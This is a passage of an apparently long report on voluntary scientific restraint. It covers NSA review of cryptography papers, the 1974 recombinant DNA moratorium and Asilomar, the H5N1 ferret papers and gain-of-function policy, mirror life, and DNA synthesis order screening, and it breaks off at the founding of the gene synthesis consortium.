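In the late 1970s the NSA, which deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own, began warning cryptographers that their papers might damage national security. Unlike the oil importers, who could judge the case for quotas because everyone knew that Texas wells were standing idle, cryptographers could not judge these warnings for themselves because the evidence was secret. Until the mid-1970s, the agency had few outsiders to worry about. The government could control the subject by classifying its own research and employing most of the people who understood it, according to *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment.

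### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the agency

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which each user has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key needed to decrypt it. Two strangers can therefore communicate secretly over an open line without first sharing a secret key.

The NSA had considered the idea of public-key cryptography classified. Three researchers at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had already developed it in 1973 under the name "non-secret encryption", according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, written for the NSA's history centre. GCHQ did not admit this until 1997. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work and reached the same result only about three years later, which suggests that withholding their paper would at most have delayed public knowledge of the idea.

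The NSA's main worries were that foreign governments might learn from published research that their codes were weak and replace them, and that academics might happen to discover principles the US government used in its own codes. Such a discovery could do damage for a long time, because some American encoding equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War and the agency was designing systems to last until 2030. In 1979 an NSA mathematician, Robert Kibler, wrote that the "surest hardship" would be the growing education of the rest of the world.

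There was also a security argument for publication. Businesses were starting to depend on electronic communications, and foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with business data. A 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, criticized a policy that assumed civilian cryptography and national security were necessarily in conflict. It described weak civilian systems as a growing security threat in themselves.

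### Export law, patents and grants

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that presenting them might expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Meyer, a member of the institute, gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

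The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and the government did nothing. But because of the letter, Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself, and he did so while the students stood silently beside him, as he recalls in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*. The export rules were vague enough that even a letter with no official backing could make a university cautious.

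The Invention Secrecy Act gave the NSA firmer power by requiring the patent office to issue a secrecy order whenever the agency asked for one. On April 21, 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device he had invented. He faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked. The patent office did not tell him why the device was dangerous, how long the order would last or how he could appeal.

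Davida found the order almost impossible to obey. He learned of it by telephone, while students waiting to see him listened to the conversation. His department might already have sent the technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had to name the people he had sent it to. He told Congress he had worried about having to prove he was not the source of a leak. The university's chancellor protested, newspapers took up the story, and the patent office withdrew the order in June.

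At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller had invented for radio and telephone users. Nicolai publicly accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The patent office lifted that order in October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in early 1980.

The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. He had authorized the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that doubtful cases should be resolved in favour of national security. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), he later complained that the inventors' publicists were using the order to advertise the scrambler.

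Inman also said that an order would not have been considered if Davida had published in an academic journal instead of seeking a patent. A researcher could therefore avoid the law by giving up patent protection. After the two cases, Inman required a board of senior employees to agree before the NSA asked for an order. He told Congress in 1980 that the agency had rescinded 62 orders in one recent year and had seven left, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

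The NSA could also apply pressure through research grants, although the National Science Foundation (NSF) controlled the money. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. The NSF staff replied that they had checked and that no such directive covered research. One visitor said the NSA would have to get a law passed. The NSF did agree to let NSA experts comment on the technical quality of grant proposals.

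In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA public-key system, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman told the journal *Science* that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself, and that Adleman's proposal and one from his colleague Ronald Rivest seemed like good choices for its first grants. But Wallerstein reports that Inman gave the NSF another reason in his letters, that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. Adleman said he would not take the agency's money in that climate. He wondered whether he would lose his funding if the NSA classified his work and he objected.

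The NSF funded Adleman that December, on condition that he submit any potentially classifiable results before publication and wait up to sixty days for a decision. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to the same terms. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other specialists for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981 after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording.

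### Inman's warnings

Inman took the dispute public in October 1978, in the first press interview any NSA director had given. He told *Science* that he wanted to discuss what lay between "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom". He would have liked powers over cryptography like those the Atomic Energy Act gave officials over nuclear secrets. He implied that the administration might propose legislation within months.

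In a speech the following January, Inman said he knew of no limit on publishing private cryptographic research inside the United States, and that its uncontrolled spread posed "serious dangers" to the country. He said any restriction should cover only a central core of critical information, and that the government should have to justify it before a court and compensate anyone who lost money. Later, as deputy director of the CIA, he twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it voluntarily.

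The threat of a new law was probably weaker than Inman made it sound. The Defense and Commerce departments were supposed to propose a joint policy on cryptography but could not agree on one. Defense wanted to keep the controls on patents and exports, while Commerce wanted to minimize them. In early 1980 Commerce told Congress that monitoring technical publications would be extremely expensive and largely ineffective. The House Committee on Government Operations found that efforts to restrict public cryptography raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity".

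Researchers still had reason to worry about existing export laws. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a meeting of photo-optical engineers. Cryptographers could see that officials were willing to use such pressure whether or not Congress passed Inman's law.

Inman told Congress in March 1980 that a system for policing ideas would not work unless the people it regulated had agreed to it. Agreement was difficult because his evidence of harm was secret. At the same hearing, he said an intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information through publication, but he could not describe them to the members present.

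### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, brought the two sides together by creating the Public Cryptography Study Group. The NSF funded the group, which first met in March 1980. The nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. Davida represented the IEEE's Computer Society. The chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor in Milwaukee when Davida received his secrecy order.

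Because secrecy rules prevented the NSA from proving that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security, Schwartz suggested that the members accept this as a starting point. In May they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint on publication, but reserved judgment on whether it would be desirable. The mathematician Cipher Deavours, who attended as an observer, compared the group to biologists asked to assess physics. He complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had worked as consultants for the NSA.

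The group considered and rejected compulsory prior review. Its members had not sought security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. A draft from the autumn of 1980 was "largely, but not completely, voluntary", because a committee could still advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop a disputed paper. The group's 1981 plan left the final decision to authors and publishers.

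Under the plan, the NSA would consult the technical societies about which areas of research to cover and then invite authors to submit manuscripts. An author would send a paper to the agency and a journal at the same time. The NSA would return it promptly with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explain them "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors did not have to submit papers or follow the advice.

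This gave the NSA much less control than the physicists' review committee of 1940 had, because journals did not have to wait for an answer. An author who appealed might have to argue against reasons the agency would not fully disclose, but the science adviser's appointees formed a majority, and an author who lost could publish anyway.

Davida alone refused to endorse the plan. In a minority report he argued against any restraint, partly because nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He had told Congress that microprocessors now let people turn an abstract idea into a machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report when it asked for controls.

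Davida's technical objection was strong. Inman wanted to leave basic research alone and restrict only the most sensitive information, but in public-key cryptography a piece of number theory could be the essential part of a working code. Davida's political fear was also reasonable, because the group had first considered compulsory review and Inman had wanted it. However, the voluntary scheme did not lead to a law, and in 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment found that the NSA still had no statutory authority to require review of independent private research. According to *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, Inman later praised the scheme to Congress as a model.

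### What happened to the papers

By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers to the NSA for review, according to Wallerstein. The agency thought two of them had implications for national security and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Technology's Stories gives a total of 25 papers for 1982. By 1984 the total had reached about 200. The agency had challenged nine of them, and the authors modified six and withdrew three.

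On these figures, the NSA objected to fewer than one paper in twenty, and no author who received an objection published the paper unchanged. That is a remarkable record for a scheme without penalties. But the figures for challenged papers come from the NSA, and they do not show how much the changes mattered or why the three authors withdrew their papers. The figures also leave out papers that authors never submitted for review.

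Participation seems to have been fairly wide. Wallerstein estimated in 1982 that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. Two hundred submissions in about three years would be a large share of that output, although the field was growing and the true share is uncertain. Taking part was also easy for most authors. They could submit to a journal without waiting for the NSA, which raised no objection to more than 95% of the papers. Only nine known cases therefore tested the scheme, and the public record does not show how difficult any of them was.

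The NSA was not entirely satisfied, because it disliked the precedent and worried that a paper could reach a journal's reviewers before NSA staff had finished reading it. It most feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical advance that might slip through review and do serious damage. A low rate of objections was little reassurance if one such paper mattered more than the other 199. The agency expected the danger to grow as companies took an interest in cryptography and more researchers entered the field.

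### Commercial and foreign research

The NSA had helped create interest in cryptography outside government. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method for scrambling data that IBM had developed with the NSA's assistance. The government published how DES worked. Banks and other businesses began using DES and public-key methods, and the market became international. The NSA could appeal to an American professor's sense of duty, but a foreign researcher had little reason to send it a manuscript, and a company might have customers waiting for its product.

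In 1987 some participants still considered the review arrangement reasonably satisfactory. It appears to have lost importance gradually, as the agency concentrated on products instead of papers. In 1986 the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing DES products for government use from 1988 and offer its own secret designs instead. Some companies worried that these designs might let the agency eavesdrop on them. Export licences gave the agency more influence over what American firms could sell abroad, and a licence refusal was binding, unlike the agency's advice to authors.

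In June 1992 the NSA told Joe Abernathy, a reporter at the *Houston Chronicle*, that it had "no role in limiting the power of cryptographic schemes" that Americans used at home. In its written answers, reproduced in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy 1992), the agency defended export controls but did not mention the review of academic papers. It said it approved more than 90 percent of the cryptographic products that the State Department referred to it for export licences. That figure does not count products that companies weakened or never tried to export because they expected a refusal.

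Open research helped people find weaknesses in systems they depended on. In 1979 Inman listed scholars' publication of sophisticated attacks on commercial cryptographic equipment among the developments that concerned the agency. Such papers could help an attacker, but they also gave buyers and manufacturers a chance to replace vulnerable equipment. By 1992 outside researchers had raised the possibility that someone could choose weak prime numbers for a proposed federal standard on digital signatures, which verify who sent a message. The NSA thought critics had exaggerated the problem, but it designed a procedure for avoiding the weak primes, and the civilian standards agency planned to allow larger numbers.

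In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences review had reached a similar conclusion about research in general. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that the reviewers thought "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. The NSA later moved in the same direction. It supported looser export rules for cryptography in the late 1990s, and its defensive branch had by then quietly begun working to improve the security of civilian communications, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

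The ideas that Diffie and Hellman published now underlie most security protocols in regular use on the internet, including those that protect banking and shopping. Bomgardner concludes that "the cryptologic world did not end" and that the NSA kept carrying out its mission successfully. Outsiders can check the first claim more easily than the second, because the intelligence lost to stronger foreign codes is still secret. Inman came to think he should have worried less about the research. In an interview quoted in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), he said he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

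## Biologists pause their own research: recombinant DNA and bird flu

Cryptographers who sent papers to the NSA could continue their research while they waited for an answer. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists went further and asked their colleagues to stop some experiments, because they were worried about accidents. National security became part of the debate after someone mailed anthrax spores to several American public figures in 2001. In 2011 the US government asked two journals to leave out details of bird flu research that might help a terrorist.

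### The 1974 letter

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. By 1973 they could put the joined DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The scientists mostly used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already postponed an experiment because colleagues feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

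At a conference in 1973, scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in *Science* on July 26, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter asked only for caution in work with other animal DNA.

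They also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. An international meeting early in 1975 would review the whole question. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". The claim to be first is fair. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the moratorium with the physicists' attempt of 1939, but the physicists had wanted to withhold papers while they continued their experiments. Universal compliance is harder to confirm, because nobody inspected laboratories and a scientist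 who had secretly done a deferred experiment could hardly have published it. Still, no violation has come to light in half a century, in a field full of ambitious rivals who had reason to report one.

The biologists had some advantages over Leo Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy in 1939 from a marginal position at Columbia. The letter's eleven signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method, and several others who were already using it, so the scientists best placed to break the moratorium had proposed it themselves. The signers also asked for a short wait. The meeting came seven months after the letter, and few laboratories were far enough along to lose much in that time.

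### Asilomar and the rules of 1976

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with lawyers and sixteen journalists. Some of the scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the restrictions. The lawyers warned that laboratories could face lawsuits and outside regulation if something went wrong.

The meeting replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out the principles. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and others were biological, chiefly weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to keep deferring a few experiments they thought too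 dangerous for any existing facility.

In June 1976, less than two years after the letter, NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. A scientist who ignored them could lose NIH funding.

Critics, including Jonathan King, an MIT biologist in the radical group Science for the People, objected to the way NIH had written the rules. Time reported that David Hogness of Stanford, who was himself putting fruit fly genes into bacteria, had chaired the subcommittee that drafted them. The concern about his stake in the research had merit, although he had also signed the 1974 letter and few people without such a stake understood the work well enough to write rules for it. The full committee later tightened his subcommittee's draft.

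### The breach of 1977 and the companies

The best-known breach occurred after the moratorium had ended and the new rules had taken effect. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich and his colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. To carry the gene, they used a small loop of DNA that NIH's advisory committee had approved in January but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich learned of the mistake around March 1. His department head, William Rutter, discussed it with an NIH deputy director, and on March 19 Ullrich destroyed the bacteria.

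He then repeated the work with a second carrier, which NIH certified on April 18 even though it was less safe than the first. On May 23 the university's scientists announced their success at a press conference without mentioning the earlier experiment. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported in October that the California scientists had admitted breaking the rules, and that other scientists were asking how they had finished so quickly. A Harvard group doing similar experiments was taking much longer.

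The breach put nobody in much danger, but it took more than six months to become public, and suspicious rivals seem to have done more to expose it than any official check. The NIH office responsible for the rules had a director and a staff of one, and it usually kept no record of telephone calls. The deputy director forgot until October that Rutter had called him in March. NIH officials did not want to act as regulators and lacked the resources to do so.

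The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that did without NIH grants, such as Genentech, which Boyer helped found in 1976 and which was one of the first to use recombinant DNA commercially. NIH asked companies to follow the guidelines voluntarily and later offered to review their plans, but it could not compel them to submit any. Companies had reasons to cooperate, since Congress was considering bills that would have made the rules binding on everyone and an accident could have ruined a young company. No public count shows how fully they complied. Companies without NIH support have remained outside the guidelines ever since. NIH (2026) describes the guidelines as a condition of award for the institutions it supports, and the broader biosafety policy it proposed in August 2026 would keep the same limit.

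### What Asilomar left out

The organizers kept biological weapons and the deliberate alteration of human genes off the agenda. They had only a few days and wanted to settle a question of laboratory safety, and the narrow agenda probably helped them agree. A treaty banning biological weapons was also about to come into force. But the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons at about that time. Guidelines on sealed cabinets could not stop a government from making a dangerous organism on purpose.

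Nobody spoke for the public either, including laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories, though journalists could report the discussion. Some of those neighbors soon took part through local government. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, stopped the riskier experiments for several months. In 1977 it passed an ordinance that made the NIH rules binding on everyone in the city, including companies.

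By then many scientists wished that Berg had kept quiet. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* recounts a television interview in March 1977 in which he tried to avoid saying whether he regretted speaking out, then answered that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. That does not make the moratorium a mistake, because nobody had the evidence in 1974. But it suggests that the scientists were lucky to be able to test the hazard and then end the restraint, whereas a weapons risk depends on what some unknown person might do.

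### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a type of bird flu first detected in people in 1997. It rarely infects people and almost never spreads between them, but about 59 percent of those known to have caught it had died by early 2012. The true death rate was probably lower, since doctors are more likely to test very ill patients.

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported that they had made H5N1 viruses that spread between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The results gave governments a reason to prepare vaccines and showed them what to look for in wild viruses. But a virus that could cause a pandemic might now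 escape from a laboratory, and someone could try to copy it from a published paper.

The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. The board advises on dual-use research, which is done for peaceful ends but has results that could also help someone cause serious harm. Its members unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. On December 20, 2011, officials passed this advice to the authors and journals as a non-binding request. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board's explanation, in which the board calls its recommendation "unprecedented" in the life sciences.

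Officials also promised to find a secure way to give the full details to researchers and health agencies that needed them. This was hard because hundreds of people around the world might have had a good claim, and each additional reader made a leak more likely. The World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the affair must not undermine a recent agreement under which countries where H5N1 circulates would share virus samples in return for a share of the benefits.

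The request also came very late, after the researchers had finished the experiments and sent the papers to journals, and after Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in September. David Relman, a board member, said nobody wanted to discuss such questions "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. A review before NIH funded the work would have left more options, including a different experiment.

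### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

On January 20, 2012, the two teams and other leading influenza researchers announced a moratorium of their own. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reported 39 signatories. For 60 days they would do no research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. They said they wanted time to explain the work's benefits and their precautions, and to let governments and others discuss them, but they did not concede that the work was too dangerous.

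NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said the same day that they and other US agencies conducting or funding such research would abide by the pause. A researcher with US funding who broke it would therefore have defied a funder as well as colleagues. No breach is known, but as in 1974, nobody inspected for compliance.

In February a WHO meeting of flu researchers and health officials favoured extending the pause beyond 60 days and eventually publishing the research in full. After almost eight months, some of the leading researchers were arguing that anyone with approval from their government and institution should go back to work. The pause ended in January 2013. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, a letter to *Science* from Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, declared that the aims of the pause "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in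 others". The United States was among the countries that had not finished their rules, so the work restarted at different times in different places.

The papers had come out long before. On March 29 and 30, 2012, the board met again to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publication of Fouchier's after further revision. NIH explained that the members had seen clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on how the disease spread and relevant security information, and had heard from more influenza experts. The board also concluded that the results would directly help people monitoring the virus.

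One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The six votes against Fouchier's paper show that the new information had not persuaded everyone. But the earlier request had depended on a secure channel for sharing the details. That channel still didn't exist in March, so the practical choice was between publishing everything and keeping the details from the health agencies too.

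Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May. The Dutch government said that European controls on dual-use exports required Fouchier to obtain a licence before he sent his manuscript to an American journal. Scudellari reported in April (*H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*) that he was prepared to ignore the rule. He then applied under protest, received the licence within days, and published in *Science* in June.

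The American government had asked Fouchier to hold back details but had no legal power to make him do it. His own government, in the Netherlands, had that power under its export rules and used it after the Americans had changed their minds. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) describes how the affair later led Dutch officials to organize discussions on clarifying the rules. If publishing a scientific method counts as exporting it, a government can use existing export law to turn a request for restraint into an order.

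### From moratoriums to funding conditions

Officials soon stopped relying on the researchers' goodwill. In March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government issued a general policy on reviewing the dual-use research it funded. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the government released further rules for work on H5N1 and other pathogens in February 2013, a month after the voluntary pause ended.

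The next pause came from the White House. In 2014 federal laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. Officials also asked scientists who already had funding, public or private, to pause voluntarily. The government allowed new funding again in December 2017, after setting up case-by-case review.

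The researchers who paused their work in 2012 decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume. From 2014, officials made both decisions, and scientists who disagreed could only seek funding elsewhere.

The White House widened the rules again in May 2024, although the new rules were narrower than those proposed the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). They were due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended much of the research in the meantime. According to a notice on the University of Maine website, NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" or in places without adequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese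 report, says that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics of the pause point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

The order's deadlines for a new policy passed in 2025 without one being published (Reason, 2025). The government released the policy on July 20, 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. The ban would almost certainly cover the ferret experiments of 2011. A single independent body must review research that only might produce such an outcome. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current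 funding and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years.

A university that takes any of this money must check all its life science research and report yearly on any privately funded work of the banned kind. But the government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop such research everywhere in the country. The rules are still voluntary for institutions without federal funding, which are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight and warned that failure to do so may affect their chances of getting grants and contracts later. Companies that never intend to apply have little to fear from that warning, as was also the case in 1976.

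Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought officials meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expected the bans to weaken the response to future outbreaks. A spokesman for the society said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

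Much depends on how agencies interpret the wording, and in late November 2026 researchers still didn't know how they would. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The first fell on November 17. A week later, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for guidance, and listed none from NIH. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says flagged projects will remain paused until the agency has set its requirements. By late November, some scientists had been waiting about a year and a half, longer than the whole voluntary pause on H5N1, and they had no say in when their wait would end.

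### Mirror life

In December 2024 biologists again called for restraint, this time over mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect or digest it. Much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness, but it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and an engineer might enable it to use others.

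A group of 38 scientists set out these risks in *Science* and in a 299-page technical report. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes their warning that they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. They proposed that nobody create mirror bacteria, or fund attempts to do so, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

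Some of the authors had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they did not believe anyone was still pursuing it. Like the signatories of 1974, they gave up work they might have done. But they gave up little, because a mirror cell was still a distant prospect, and the proposal will not be properly tested until somebody is able to make one.

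The call for restraint on mirror life has attracted broad support. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that "the ability to develop [mirror life] is growing", according to BBC Science Focus. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

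The sharper dispute is over the research that leads up to a mirror cell. Mirror versions of proteins and smaller molecules could make good drugs because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions. According to a United Nations University summary, the UN board considers the risk from these molecules low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. But some tools useful for making the molecules could also help researchers build a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make such drugs much easier to produce, but building one would also solve one of the hardest parts of making a mirror cell.

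Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, addressed the question in a *Nature* commentary in September 2025 (listed in *Mirror Life*, 2025). He considers a complete mirror organism far beyond present science and does not think the prospect of one justifies stopping the molecular research. His opponents reply that this is the best time to agree on a limit, before anyone has a career or a product that depends on crossing it. Both sides have a point, but much of the burden of an early limit would fall on Zhu's laboratory, and none on most of the people who have endorsed the moratorium.

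The US government will not fund the "creation of mirror organisms", according to a footnote in its July 2026 policy. According to 虎嗅网, no government had yet passed a law against creating them, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban made sense at this stage.

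## DNA synthesis companies screen their orders

Scientists who declare a moratorium can pause only their own experiments. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus might still be able to buy the genetic material for it, because hundreds of companies make DNA to order. Since the early 2000s, some of these companies have voluntarily checked their orders and turned down those that looked dangerous.

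Customers order synthetic DNA by entering a sequence on a supplier's website, and the supplier mails them a vial. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026) gives prices as low as 7 to 9 cents per base pair, the unit of DNA length, so a gene of 1,000 base pairs can cost less than $100. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, among other things. Companies also sell short single strands of DNA, called oligonucleotides, and benchtop synthesizers, which let laboratories make their own DNA.

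In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from a live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant it as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the attempts at screening that followed.

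### How a company checks an order

The main scheme is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to follow a common protocol. A member's software compares each order, and the proteins its DNA would produce, with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with large public collections of known genes. If the order resembles an entry in the pathogen and toxin database, a human expert decides whether to accept it, reject it or ask more about the customer.

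Companies also check their customers. Under the 2009 protocol, buyers had to name their institution and provide a shipping address and contact details, and the company compared their names with government lists of restricted people. Anyone ordering DNA from a regulated pathogen also had to explain what they would use it for. Under American guidance, a company that still has doubts should contact the FBI.

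The expert's decision is often difficult because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones. In 2010 a National Academies study concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous. Companies therefore relied mainly on lists of organisms that governments already regulated, which gave them a clear rule but left out harmful sequences from unlisted organisms.

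### The protocol of 2009

Blue Heron Biotechnology was one of the first companies to screen its orders, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it agreed to test new screening software. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to produce the smallpox virus without authority. The law defined the virus so broadly that the definition arguably covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that they might help commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order.

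In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a small piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped him choose a piece that was as harmless as possible. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed an association to agree on security practices and lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The association depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

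Three years later, the industry nearly settled on a weaker standard. A group of German companies had drafted a code under which human experts would examine doubtful orders. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest suppliers, proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list. The automatic check would be faster and cheaper but would catch fewer dangerous orders. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the automatic check was worse than what many companies already did, and the two suppliers had withdrawn their proposal by September 2009.

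That November, GeneArt and DNA2.0 founded the IGSC with Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. The group's protocol did require human review. According to the trade publication GEN, the five founders made 80 percent of all synthesized genes. ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founding announcement, invited any company with significant business in gene synthesis to join.

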